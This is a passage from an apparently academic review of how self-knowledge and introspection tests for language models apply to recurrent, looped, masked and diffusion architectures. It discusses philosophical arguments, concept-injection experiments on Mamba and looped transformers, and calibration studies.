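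Such a machine could also do very well on tests of self-knowledge. Suppose it stores exactly one reply for each possible conversation, and replies "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. The programmers could store "yes" for when someone asks whether it knows the capital, and "a" for when someone asks for the second letter of the answer it would give. If they kept all the entries consistent, the machine would predict its own replies perfectly. It could also beat an outside model trained on a sample of its replies, since no sample would contain every entry. It would then satisfy Binder and colleagues' criterion without checking anything about itself.

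Denying that the machine has self-knowledge requires a condition on how a model produces its reports, and a definition with that condition is no longer purely behavioural. Lindsey's requirement of an internal representation is one such condition. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise defines introspection by internal architecture as well as by inputs and outputs.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block discusses an estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a behavioural definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so a single logically possible counterexample refutes it. One could amend the definition to exclude systems whose size grows exponentially with the length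 of the conversation. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it places a condition on internal processing.

His reply is much weaker against a behavioural test than against a behavioural definition. Researchers testing a real model can rule out a table of that size, and a smaller table fails on any prompt whose answer isn't stored. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 and so can't supply 13 × 12. Stored replies are a poor explanation when a model predicts its answers to prompts it has never seen, as Binder and colleagues' models did. Outputs can therefore be good evidence of self-knowledge even if they don't define it.

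McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the table is unintelligent. He points out that programmers need not invent the replies. If a program could model a human mind, automatic rules could convert that program into a table with the same replies, and we should then grant the table whatever mental states we granted the program. *Behaviorism and psychologism* also objects to Block, but argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

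McDermott's reply works for some kinds of self-knowledge but not others. Suppose engineers run a language model on every possible prompt and store the replies in a lookup table. If the model declined questions it couldn't answer, the table will decline the same ones, and its claims about which questions it can answer will be just as accurate. But a stored statement that correctly described the model's activations is false of the table, which has no activations.

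Block's argument also does not favour transformers over other architectures. He describes Martians who behave as people do but whose minds work very differently, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Psychologism excludes at least one kind of processing but does not require all intelligent beings to process information in the same way. A definition of self-knowledge could likewise exclude lookup tables and still cover recurrent, looped and diffusion models. It would have to specify what an internal state does, such as tracking another state and affecting the report, rather than which part of the network holds it. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) draws the same distinction for consciousness, separating functionalism, which concerns the roles of states inside a system, from behaviourism, which concerns only what the system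 does.

### The unfolding argument

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) used the equivalence of recurrent and feedforward networks to argue against theories that say consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another. According to integrated information theory, for example, a feedforward network is never conscious and a recurrent one always is.

Their argument has four premises. Scientists rely on measurements based on people's reports to study consciousness. Every recurrent system has a feedforward equivalent with the same inputs and outputs. No experiment can distinguish the two unless it measures their internal workings. Scientists can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out how the brain produces it. They conclude that the theories are false if they imply that the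 feedforward equivalent is conscious, and that no experiment can test them if they imply that it isn't, despite its identical reports.

The equivalence between networks also applies to self-knowledge, because it is a mathematical result that doesn't depend on what the outputs are about. A correct report alone therefore can't show that a model used recurrence, attention or any other particular mechanism to produce it.

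The dilemma does not apply here, because researchers have other ways to check whether a self-report is true. They can set a model's temperature, mark its answers, count its risky choices or add a vector to its activations. They can also look inside a network for a representation of its own state, if they first define what would count as one. Two models with the same outputs may differ in whether they meet Lindsey's definition, but the definition is still testable.

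In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply to their critics that causal structure theories would leave us unable to trust even reports of first-person experience. A definition of self-knowledge with internal conditions doesn't have this consequence, because a report can be accurate and useful even if the model that produced it fails those conditions.

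Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, extends the argument to other replacements, including lookup tables and the shortest program that gives the same outputs. If a theory's prediction about consciousness changes when one of these replaces the original system, he counts the theory as refuted, because the evidence from reports has stayed the same. If the prediction depends only on outputs, he calls the theory trivial, because the evidence also consists of outputs and can never conflict with it. He concludes that no testable, non-trivial theory could imply that today's language models are conscious.

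The charge of triviality doesn't apply to a definition of self-knowledge that requires accuracy, because a model can sound well informed about itself and be wrong, as in Song, Lederman and colleagues' temperature study. The charge would apply to a definition that only required a model to sound as if it had self-knowledge.

Doerig and colleagues count stimulation of the brain through electrodes as part of the input, so experiments that use it still concern inputs and outputs. By the same reasoning, the vector injected in concept injection is an input, and the test is behavioural. But then two models are equivalent only if they also respond alike to injections, and models that give the same replies to text may still respond differently to injections.

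The systems in Kanai and Ma's example stop being equivalent when an experimenter changes their internal states. If the experimenter holds y at 1 in the recurrent system, every later output is 1. In the unrolled network, setting y₁ to 1 changes x₂, but the network still computes y₂ in the usual way, so x₃ may be 0. To get the same effect, the experimenter has to set y₁, y₂ and every later copy. The lookup table has no y to set. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) describes a table's response to changes in intermediate states as undefined or degenerate. Kanai and Ma conclude from such differences that an account of consciousness should include internal interventions as well as ordinary inputs. The differences also mean that an injection test of self-knowledge designed for one architecture may have no exact counterpart in another.

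### What the tests assume about a model

Researchers comparing architectures want models that differ in little else. Michaelov, Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Revenge of the Fallen?*, used three such families, the transformer Pythia and the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV, to predict how people process language. All three were trained on the same collection of English text. The largest versions in the study had 2.78 billion parameters for Pythia, 2.77 billion for Mamba and 2.98 billion for RWKV. If these models differed in self-knowledge, differences in training data would be unlikely to explain it.

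These are base models, however, and most of the tests assume that a model follows instructions. When asked whether it detects an injected thought, a base model may continue with another question or a line of dialogue. Researchers could fine-tune all three families to answer, but the training might also teach the models what to say. They could instead compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. With a masked language model, they could make the same comparison at a blank, but they would have to choose where to put the blank. In either case, they should also try the format on questions with known answers, because failing those would show only that the model can't do the task.

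Injection tests require a place to add the vector. Mamba has a recurrent memory, but like a transformer it also has a residual stream where the vector can be added. Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, read activations from the residual streams of Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m, halfway through each network. The vectors there have 768 numbers in Mamba and 512 in Pythia, so researchers can't add one model's "bread" vector to the other. They have to compute a new one and choose a comparable strength.

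Nagaraj and colleagues claim that the two models represent nearly the same concepts. They broke each model's activations into thousands of features and paired every Mamba feature with the Pythia feature that was active on the most similar set of tokens. Their measure of overlap was

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of tokens on which the two features were active. They count 99.98% of Mamba's features as aligned because J was above 0.35. But the highest value for any pair was only 0.41, so even the best-matched features were active together on fewer than half of the tokens that activated either. The researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results and had no baseline from random pairs. The study confirms that researchers can intervene at a similar place in both models, but it is weak evidence that a vector would have the same meaning there.

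The same injection also affects later tokens differently in the two architectures. In a transformer, a vector added at one token changes the keys and values that later layers store for that token, and every later token can attend to these. In Mamba, it changes what later layers write into their recurrent states, and processing subsequent tokens may weaken or overwrite that change. An experimenter could also alter the recurrent state directly. The nearest equivalent in a transformer is to edit the attention cache, as G. and Lindsey did when they replaced the entries for a user's request. They could replace those entries alone because the cache stores each token's entries separately. Swapping a recurrent model's state usually replaces the traces of all the preceding text.

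To inject a vector into a looped transformer, researchers have to choose a pass as well as a layer. A layer that runs four times gets the vector four times if they inject it on every pass. In the simplest diffusion models, an injection during one step affects later steps only if it changes a word in the draft.

Song, Lederman and colleagues' definition is also hard to apply across architectures, because it compares a model with outsiders that use no more computation than it does. A recurrent model does the same amount of work for each new token, while a transformer's attention does more as the text grows. A recurrent model and a transformer that use the same amount of computation on a 100-token prompt will therefore use different amounts on a 10,000-token one, so researchers would have to fix a length of text before deciding which outsiders to include.

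Looped transformers can also do a lot of computation before they write anything. *To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares them with ordinary transformers that write out their reasoning. Both do extra computation, but a looped transformer keeps the intermediate results in its activations. To add eight numbers, a model that writes one sum at a time needs seven steps, while one that adds pairs in parallel needs three passes: four sums, then two, then one. In Xu and Sato's analysis, the number of written steps grows with the size of a computation, and the number of passes grows with its depth, the longest chain of operations that must happen in order. But they find that written reasoning with random sampling is better suited to some problems that call for approximate answers. Unlike Ouro and Huginn, their formal model lets every token attend to later ones.

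In Binder and colleagues' self-prediction tests, models had to answer without written reasoning and failed when a prediction depended on many tokens. A looped transformer might predict itself better by using extra passes to work out more of its answer. That would be a real ability, but it could come from more computation rather than better access to its own states. Researchers can check this by giving the outside model used for comparison the same number of passes.

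### The model's own present state

Definitions such as Kammerer and Frankish's concern a system's current states, and architectures differ in what could count as current. Kanai and Ma's mathematics suggests a common way to decide. They treat two states, s and s′, as equivalent if they lead to the same outputs whatever comes next:

s ~ s′ if output(s, w) = output(s′, w) for every possible later input w

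They consider this too coarse for consciousness because it ignores internal mechanisms. It is still useful here because it identifies what a model has carried forward from its earlier processing. If that carried state is equivalent with or without an injection, no later report can depend on the injection, so any correct answer is correct by chance.

In a transformer, the carried state consists of the attention cache and the text. Each token's cache entries don't change after the model writes them, so traces of earlier states survive alongside the present one. In a recurrent model, the carried state is the recurrent state, and traces of earlier states survive only as part of the present one. A looped transformer also has a cache, but it passes a vector from each pass to the next as well. Later tokens can use its earlier passes only if the software stores keys and values for every pass, not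 just the last.

The simplest diffusion models carry only the half-finished draft from one step to the next. Anyone can read the draft, so a model that reports on an earlier step has no private evidence about it. If a reply contains both an answer and the words "I am sure", the model may also settle "sure" before it settles the answer, and then the word can't report confidence in the finished answer. Researchers would need to record the order in which the model filled in the words, or ask about confidence in a separate conversation. A masked language model that fills its blanks in a single pass carries nothing forward, so it can report only on the activations of that pass.

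The sizes of these memories can be compared directly. Pythia-2.8B has 32 layers, and in each one it stores a key and a value of 2,560 numbers for every token:

2 × 32 × 2,560 = 163,840 numbers per token

Mamba-2 2.7B, from the second version of the Mamba design, has 64 layers. Leaving aside a small buffer for the latest tokens, each layer has a state of 5,120 × 128 numbers:

64 × 5,120 × 128 = 41,943,040 numbers in all

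Dividing the second figure by the first shows that the two memories are the same size after 256 tokens, or roughly a long paragraph. Pythia's cache is smaller than Mamba-2's state before that point and larger after it. At 2,048 tokens, the longest text Pythia was built to handle, the cache is eight times as large as the state.

If Mamba-2 failed to report an injection made 100 tokens earlier, a shortage of memory would be a poor explanation, because its state holds more than twice as many numbers as Pythia's cache at that length. A shortage becomes more plausible on longer texts. These counts are only a rough guide, because either model may use its numbers inefficiently.

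How each memory is organised probably matters more. A transformer can select an earlier token's entries when the question arrives. A recurrent model has to retain the information while it reads the intervening text, before anything indicates that the question will come. If each new token weakened an old trace by 1%, about 8% would remain after 256 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. Mamba can avoid such fading by leaving its state almost unchanged, but it must have learned to do so for that trace. Ordinary training rewards retaining information that helps to predict text, which may not include whether the model's activations were unusual.

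A recurrent model that fails to report a state injected earlier may have detected it at the time and then lost the information. Researchers can test for this by varying the distance between the injection and the question, and by asking the model to recall a word from the same place in the text. If it recalls the word but not the injection, general memory loss can't explain the failure. If it recalls neither, the test provides little evidence about self-knowledge.

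### Which definitions apply to which architectures

The table lists the main change that each definition, in its original form, would need for each architecture. "Masked" refers to a model that fills its blanks in a single pass, and "diffusion" refers to the simplest diffusion models. Singh and colleagues' definition has the same entry for every architecture because they offer no direct test for second-order representation, even in transformers.

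| Definition | Recurrent | Looped | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate self-report | Applies as it stands | Applies as it stands | Needs adapting: researchers place the blanks | Applies as it stands |
| Better self-prediction than an outsider (Binder and colleagues) | Applies as it stands | Applies as it stands | Needs adapting: the answer must fit the blanks | Needs adapting: fix the number of steps |
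| Causal link to the state (Comsa and Shanahan) | Applies as it stands | Needs adapting: choose a pass | Needs adapting: state and report share one pass | Needs adapting: choose a step |
| Self-representation available for control (Kammerer and Frankish) | Applies as it stands | Applies as it stands | Cannot be run: there is no later behaviour to control | Needs adapting: only the draft can carry the information |
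| Advantage over any equally cheap outside process (Song and colleagues) | Needs adapting: fix a length of text | Needs adapting: count every pass | Needs adapting: researchers place the blanks | Needs adapting: count every step |
| Accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation (Lindsey) | Needs adapting: examine the recurrent state too | Needs adapting: choose a pass | Needs adapting: state and report share one pass | Cannot be run across steps, because the link runs through the draft |
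| Privileged access and second-order representation (Singh and colleagues) | Cannot be run in full | Cannot be run in full | Cannot be run in full | Cannot be run in full |

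## Injection experiments on recurrent and looped models

Two studies from September 2026 tested whether recurrent and looped models can name a word injected into their internal states. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), Wang and Reid injected words into three generations of Mamba and a Mamba-transformer hybrid. They ran a similar test on the looped transformers Ouro and Huginn in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026). Success rates ranged from 0% to 94% and did not depend on architecture in any simple way. A model could also name the word without detecting the injection.

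### How the Jacobian lens finds a direction for a word

Both studies used the Jacobian lens to choose their vectors. Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced this method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each word, the lens finds the direction in a model's activations that makes the model more likely to output that word, either next or later in the text.

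Let h be the activation vector at some layer and z the vectors at the last layer, added up over the current token and later ones. The Jacobian ∂z/∂h records how much each entry of z changes when an entry of h changes slightly. This depends on the text, so the researchers average it over 1,000 passages from Wikipedia:

J = average of ∂z/∂h

The model scores each word w by comparing its last-layer vector with a fixed vector u_w. The direction for w at the earlier layer is therefore

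d_w = Jᵀu_w / ‖Jᵀu_w‖

Suppose h has only two entries and Jᵀu_w for "lightning" is (3, 4). Raising the first entry by 1 adds about 3 to the word's score, and raising the second by 1 adds about 4. A step of length 1 along d_w, which is (0.6, 0.8), adds about 5, more than any other step of that length. To inject the word, the researchers add a multiple of d_w to the activations.

Lindsey's vectors came from a model's activations as it read about a concept. A lens vector comes from how a change would affect the model's output, so it is by construction an efficient way to make the model say the word.

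The lens can also read activations by showing which words a vector would promote. Wang and Reid fitted a second lens to Mamba's recurrent state. In one prompt, Mamba-2 had to name the country that borders the state containing the Space Needle. The text never mentioned Seattle. At one layer, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, the word fell out of the top 100 at every layer while the model read "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token. The recurrent state can carry a concept that the residual stream temporarily stops showing, so it is a natural second place for an injection.

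### Words injected into the recurrent state

In the Mamba study, the researchers closely followed Lindsey's prompt but wrote the start of the model's answer themselves: "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about the word", followed by an opening quotation mark. They counted a trial as a success if the injected word was the model's most probable next token.

The researchers injected the vector during the question, in a band of middle layers, at eight times the average length of the activations there. Without an injection, "lightning" ranked 18,967th among Mamba-3's possible next tokens and 25,338th among Nemotron's. With the vector in the recurrent state, the word ranked first in both models.

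| Model | Parameters | Injected into the residual stream | Injected into the recurrent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2 of 99 | Has none |
| Mamba-1 | 2.8 billion | 0 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-2 | 2.7 billion | 0 of 99 | 4 of 99 |
| Mamba-3 | 1.5 billion | 6 of 101 | 49 of 101 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 30 billion, 3 billion active per token | 0 of 99 | 93 of 99 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 0 of 101 | Not tested |

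Nemotron, from the chip company Nvidia, combines Mamba-2 layers with attention layers. Qwen3.6-27B, which Wang and Reid use as the standard transformer in the looped study, is also a hybrid. According to the model description from Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops it, its 64 layers are 16 repetitions of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention, and veloGB10's *Qwen3.6 27B*, a compressed version of the model, lists it as having a recurrent state of fixed size. So 48 of the model's 64 layers have a recurrent state, and Wang and Reid did not inject anything into it. Qwen's score of 0 is best compared with the 0 that Nemotron scored when the injection was into its residual stream. Pythia is the only ordinary transformer in either study.

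The gap between the last two columns probably reflects how long each injection lasts. The researchers injected each vector during the question but read the answer afterwards. A vector in the recurrent state carries over to later tokens more directly than one in the residual stream.

Another of Wang and Reid's tests shows that the residual stream can strongly affect these models' output. The model completed a list of questions and answers that ended with a request such as "Name a country". The researchers made edits at every token of the prompt, including the last, to push the model from its usual answer, such as Canada, towards another, such as Brazil. Edits to the residual stream alone made the new word the most probable answer in 95% of trials on Mamba-3 and 92% on Nemotron. The low scores in the table therefore don't mean that the residual stream has no route to the output. Wang and Reid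 also warn that lengths in the residual stream and the recurrent state are not comparable units, so the table's two columns differ in dose.

### Looped transformers and training at each loop

In the looped study, the researchers injected a word the model was not already processing, asked the model what it was thinking of, and recorded the word's rank among all possible next tokens. At the highest injection strength, the injected word ranked first in 31% of Ouro's trials, and its median rank was 2. None of the 97 words injected into Huginn reached its top 100 at any strength, and the best of the 101 words injected into Qwen ranked 173rd.

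| Strength | Ouro | Qwen3.6-27B | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,524 | 10,533 | 15,969 |
| 0.5 | 1,809 | 1,084 | 3,755 |
| 1 | 622 | 533 | 3,935 |
| 2 | 114 | 292 | 3,798 |
| 4 | 31 | 218 | 3,422 |
| 8 | 8 | 189 | 3,151 |

The injection had some effect in every model, but only in Ouro did the word keep rising until it was close to being said.

Huginn's failure is surprising because it was the easiest of the three models to steer in the country-naming test. When the researchers swapped the concept Huginn was about to output for another, the new concept entered its top five answers in 124 of 126 trials, compared with 80% of trials for Ouro and 69% for Qwen. Intervening could therefore redirect an answer Huginn was already producing, but it could not make Huginn name a wholly new concept.

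Wang and Reid attribute this to the models' training. Ouro's developers trained it to predict the next token from its activations at the end of every loop. Huginn's developers trained only its final output, but they varied the number of loops, so the output layer had to work at many depths. Wang and Reid suggest that this weaker training signal is enough for steering an existing answer, but that naming new content requires explicit training at each loop.

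There is some evidence that the training made a difference inside the models. When the output layer was applied directly to intermediate activations, its top choice matched the next word the model went on to write 64% to 71% of the time at the ends of Ouro's loops, 15% to 25% throughout Huginn's repeated layers, and never above 9% in Qwen's layers 8 to 40. The injection result also held after further training, with a version of Ouro trained on about 8.3 million additional examples, including mathematics, code and chat, again scoring 31%.

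The account still rests on one model that succeeded and two that failed. The researchers acknowledge that Ouro and Huginn differ in other ways that could matter. Huginn feeds an encoding of the prompt back into its layers at every pass. When Wang and Reid swapped in a different prompt's encoding partway through, even as late as the twelfth of 16 passes, the final answer switched to the new prompt's in all 30 configurations they tried. Huginn seems to keep recomputing its content from the prompt, so it may lose an injected word that the prompt doesn't support.

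Training at each loop might help a looped model name injected words, but other models can do so without it. In the Mamba study, Mamba-3 and Nemotron named many words injected into their recurrent states, though neither model has loops to train.

On this account, training an output layer to read the activations at every loop makes it easier for Ouro to turn a vector for "lightning" into the word "lightning". Even if this is right, Ouro could produce the word without recognising that its activations have changed.

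### Which loop the injection enters

In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) followed Lindsey's procedure more closely than an earlier study that asked Ouro whether it noticed anything. They computed vectors for 50 concepts from the model's activations and asked Ouro an open-ended question. Another model graded whether each reply claimed detection and named the right concept. The researchers ran Ouro with one to eight loops and injected the vectors at each loop in turn, with 64 trials per concept. Their detection score subtracts the false-alarm rate.

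Detection tended to improve with more loops, but Ouro mainly detected vectors injected close to the last loop. It named concepts more accurately only when they were injected in the last loop. Chen and colleagues had hoped that looping would let a model keep monitoring its own activations, but they conclude that Ouro processes injected content only in the final loop.

Wang and Reid's experiments suggest why an early injection might go unreported. In one test, they changed an intermediate concept in a question, for example from France to Canada, so that the answer should change from Paris to Ottawa. The answer changed in 38% of trials when they edited loops 2 to 4 but in only 21% when they edited loop 2 alone. When the loop-2 edit failed, the new answer's median rank was 7 at the end of that loop but 44 by the end of loop 4, because later loops had worked out the original answer again and returned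 it to first place. If they do the same after an injection, little of the injected concept will remain when Ouro replies.

A vector that enters in the last loop avoids this correction and has few layers left to pass through, so it acts more directly on the next word. Naming succeeds only in that loop, as one would expect from steering. The detection result is harder to dismiss because the score accounts for false alarms. However, Chen and colleagues report no control for a general bias towards answering "yes". Such a bias explained essentially all of the effect that Hahami and colleagues saw in Llama 3.1 8B.

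Chen and colleagues also tested whether looping narrows the gap between what a model's activations reveal and what the model says. Ouro judged whether answers to users' questions were safe and whether solutions to mathematical problems were correct, and probes made the same judgements from its activations. With more loops, Ouro's stated judgements became more accurate, while the probes slowly became less accurate. The gap therefore narrowed partly because the information in the activations had become harder to read.

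The researchers call these judgements self-verification, but another model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the mathematical solutions, and the safety examples came from an existing dataset. Ouro was checking work it had not produced, so its accuracy is not evidence of self-knowledge. Its developers also trained it with four loops, so half of the settings, from five loops to eight, lay outside its training. The decline in the probes at those settings may not be good evidence about Ouro's normal looping.

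### Why naming the word may be plain steering

The most informative part of the test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* is the model's own claim to have detected something before it names the concept. The Mamba study removed this part by writing the claim into the start of the answer, so Mamba-3 and Nemotron would have begun the same way on a trial with no injection. Wang and Reid state that their test does not show spontaneous detection or accurate reports of unaltered states.

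The model only has to add one word to a sentence, and the injection pushes it strongly towards a particular word. When a vector eight times as long is added to an activation vector of average length, the result points within about 7 degrees of the injected direction. This creates a clear opportunity for causal bypassing, because the injection could produce the right answer without the model recognising an injected thought.

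The country-naming test shows that editing a model's recurrent state can make it say a word without the model examining that state. The test's prompts never mention injections or internal states, yet edits to the recurrent state alone made the chosen word the most probable answer in 45% of trials on Mamba-1, 61% on Mamba-2, 81% on Mamba-3 and 45% on Nemotron. These edits differ from the injections in strength and placement, so the percentages can't be directly subtracted from the injection scores.

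The models sometimes output the substituted concept even when it was the wrong answer. In one question, the researchers replaced Einstein with Newton in the model's activations and asked for the person's first name, so the new answer should have been "Isaac". When they edited both the residual stream and the recurrent state, all three Mamba models and Nemotron output "Newton". Over 90 such questions, Nemotron output the substituted concept 73 times and the answer that followed from it once.

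When the researchers edited only the recurrent state, Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Mamba-3 and Nemotron gave the edited concept on 0, 10, 14 and 31 of the 90 questions, respectively. Their injection scores of 0, 4, 49 and 93 follow the same order. This fits the idea that the injection test measures how readily a change to the recurrent state affects which word the model outputs. Four models are too few to establish this, and they rank differently on the country-naming test, so the type of prompt and edit also matters.

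The high scores are still evidence that information about the injected word remained available after the question and could control the answer. A model would need both to report an earlier state of its memory. A model that monitored itself would also have to distinguish an injected word from one that the conversation had made relevant, and none of these trials required that.

### Two Qwen models with different results

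Qwen3.6-27B scored 0 in Wang and Reid's test, which counted only whether the model named the right concept. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, the larger Qwen3-235B often claimed to detect injections but named the right concept much less often. The two results would be compatible even if they came from the same model.

In the looped study, Wang and Reid scored only the next token, which also makes naming harder. Qwen3-235B's correct guesses tended to come well into its reply, so scoring only the first possible word would miss many of them.

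The timing of the injection also matters. Wang and Reid injected the vector only during the user's instruction, whereas Lederman and Mahowald usually kept it in place during the reply, which helped Qwen3-235B name the concept. The studies also used different vectors and models of different sizes and designs.

It remains possible that Qwen3.6-27B detects injections. To find out, researchers would have to ask it a yes-or-no question with and without an injected vector, and let it generate the answer itself.

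### What else differs between the models

Pythia, Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 are similar in size and training data, so they come closest to a fair comparison of architectures. Pythia, a transformer, scores at best 2 out of 99, and the recurrent models Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 score at best 0 and 4. These models show no meaningful difference between the two architectures.

The large differences are between models that have less in common. Nemotron scored 93 from the recurrent state and Mamba-2 scored 4, although both use Mamba-2 layers, so this kind of layer can't explain the gap by itself. Nemotron also has attention layers, more parameters, different training data and a mixture-of-experts design. Size alone is not a good explanation either, because Mamba-3 did much better than Mamba-2 at about half the size.

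More capable models might score higher on the injection test because they follow the prompt better. Before any editing, Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Mamba-3 and Nemotron answered 20, 25, 27 and 49 of the 90 two-step questions correctly, which is again the order of their injection scores. But Mamba-3 named 45 more injected words than Mamba-2 while answering only two more questions, so skill at these questions probably explains little of the difference between those two models' injection scores.

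Among these models, those whose recurrent states preserved more readable information scored lower on injections. A model therefore cannot necessarily say a word that the lens can read in its state. Wang and Reid gave each model a list of 80 words and counted how many earlier words the lens could find in the state as the list grew. The average was 7.5 in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2, 5.9 in Mamba-3 and 3.1 in Nemotron.

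For this group of tests, the researchers edited the recurrent state in only 12 of the 33 layers in Mamba-1's middle band, but in every middle-band layer of Mamba-2 (33 layers) and Mamba-3 (13 layers). Mamba-1's score of 0 may partly reflect the smaller number of edited layers, especially since editing all 33 steered it quite well in the country-naming test.

Nemotron's 99 trials are enough to show that it usually names injected words under these conditions. They are much weaker evidence about hybrids in general, because every trial used the same trained network. Another hybrid with the same design but a different training run might behave differently.

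### A matched comparison

To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to train the models themselves. They could train a transformer, a Mamba model and a hybrid on the same text in the same order, with the same tokeniser and about the same number of parameters. Each design would need several training runs from different random starting weights, so that researchers could compare differences between designs with the ordinary variation between runs. All the models should then receive the same chat training, since OLMo began to distinguish trials with an injection from those without one only after training on preferred and rejected replies.

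Models with different designs may not be equally skilled after equal training, so the researchers could also compare copies that predict ordinary text equally well, even if one design took longer to reach that level. An effect of architecture would be more convincing if it appeared in both comparisons.

For looped transformers, Wang and Reid propose training runs that vary only what happens between passes. Their account could be tested with four versions of the same model, with and without training at every loop, and with and without the prompt fed back at every pass. If training at each loop is what matters, the two versions that have it should name more injected words, whether or not they receive the prompt again. If feeding the prompt back erases injected content, the two versions without it should name more of them.

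The strength of the injection needs matching as well, and vector length is a poor guide. A better measure is how much the vector changes an answer that has nothing to do with introspection. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, includes a suitable control. One of its prompts asks for the main object in a picture without mentioning injections, so an injected word that appears in the answer is there through steering. For text models, a sentence such as "The word of the day is" could serve the same purpose. The researchers would adjust the vector in each model until the injected word completed this sentence on, say, 10% of trials. They would then use the same strength in the injection question and calculate

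gain = P(names the word | asked about the injection) − P(names the word | neutral sentence)

If a model named the word on 12% of trials when asked about the injection and on 10% with the other prompt, its gain would be 2 percentage points, and nearly all its apparent success would be due to steering. A larger gain would be more interesting, but only if the two prompts were similar in length and left the same kind of blank to fill.

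Testing detection requires a separate question, without starting the model's answer in the affirmative. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues supplied only the words "The answer is" and let the model choose "yes" or "no" as its next token. The matched experiment could use this format on trials with a concept vector, with a random vector of the same length and with no vector. It could also ask the same models factual questions to measure any general bias towards "yes". The wording should vary too. In one version by Lederman and Mahowald, the model reads a transcript of the exchange and then judges from its "current internals" whether an injection took place.

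The main comparison should inject a vector into the residual stream, which all these designs have, and stop before the question, so that the vector can affect the reply only through the model's memory. Injections into the recurrent state or the attention cache would be a separate comparison, because they place information directly in memory instead of testing whether the model stores it. Testing whether the model can recall an ordinary word from the same position would again help rule out general forgetting.

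Small models of any architecture might score near zero on the detection question, which would hide any difference between architectures. In that case, the researchers could instead test whether models can locate an injection, as Zou and colleagues did. A transformer with 4 billion parameters scored well above chance on that test, and models of that size are cheap enough to train several times.

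## Confidence experiments on masked, diffusion and looped models

To test whether a model can tell when it is right, researchers need answers marked right or wrong and a measure of the model's confidence. Unlike in the injection experiments, they don't have to add anything to the model's internal states. Confidence is hard to measure in masked and diffusion models because they don't write from left to right, and so have no obvious probability for a whole answer.

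### Masked models against left-to-right models

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) compared the calibration of masked models such as BERT with that of ordinary left-to-right models. It lists 21 left-to-right models and 8 masked ones, with 109 million to 12 billion parameters, although its introduction gives a total of 23 models.

The test used 7,731 facts, such as where a particular person died. For each fact, the researchers wrote one statement per candidate answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". They took the statement with the highest score as the model's answer. A left-to-right model's score for a statement is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

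ℓ = Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

For a masked model, the researchers hid the tokens one at a time and added up their log probabilities. For both kinds of model, they then converted the scores into confidences with the sampling formula at a temperature of 1. If there were only two candidates and "Afghanistan" scored 2 points more than "Iran", the model's confidence in "Afghanistan" would be 88%.

Most models were overconfident, and the masked ones were the worst. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.40 to 0.59 for masked models, compared with 0.08 to 0.40 for the left-to-right models in the main results. But the largest masked model had only 561 million parameters, and small models of both kinds did badly. Kissling and colleagues therefore matched six pairs of models by accuracy and compared their Brier scores:

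Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence in an answer and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. When the researchers measured confidence by the gap between the top two candidates, the left-to-right models scored 0.16 to 0.22 and the masked models 0.26 to 0.29. Averaging confidence over five wordings of each fact improved both groups' scores, but the left-to-right model still did better in every pair.

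The paper concludes that masked models are less aware of their own knowledge. The matched models are weak evidence for this because they answered only about 16% to 22% of the questions correctly. In one pair, OPT-125M scored 0.186 and RoBERTa-base 0.291 (lower is better), both with an accuracy of about 16%. Giving every answer 16% confidence would have scored about 0.13, better than either model. The comparison shows that RoBERTa was more overconfident, but not that OPT could tell which of its answers were right. Larger left-to-right models did much better than a constant guess. Gemma 7B got 62% of the questions right and scored 0.134, where a constant guess would have scored about 0.23. The study had no masked model of that size.

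Kissling and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the scoring, because masked models never learn to assign a probability to a whole sentence. Hiding one token at a time may also count the same evidence more than once. The link between "Marri" and "Afghanistan" raises the score when either word is hidden, whereas a left-to-right sum includes it only once. Counting it twice would exaggerate the differences between candidates and make a masked model look more certain than it should.

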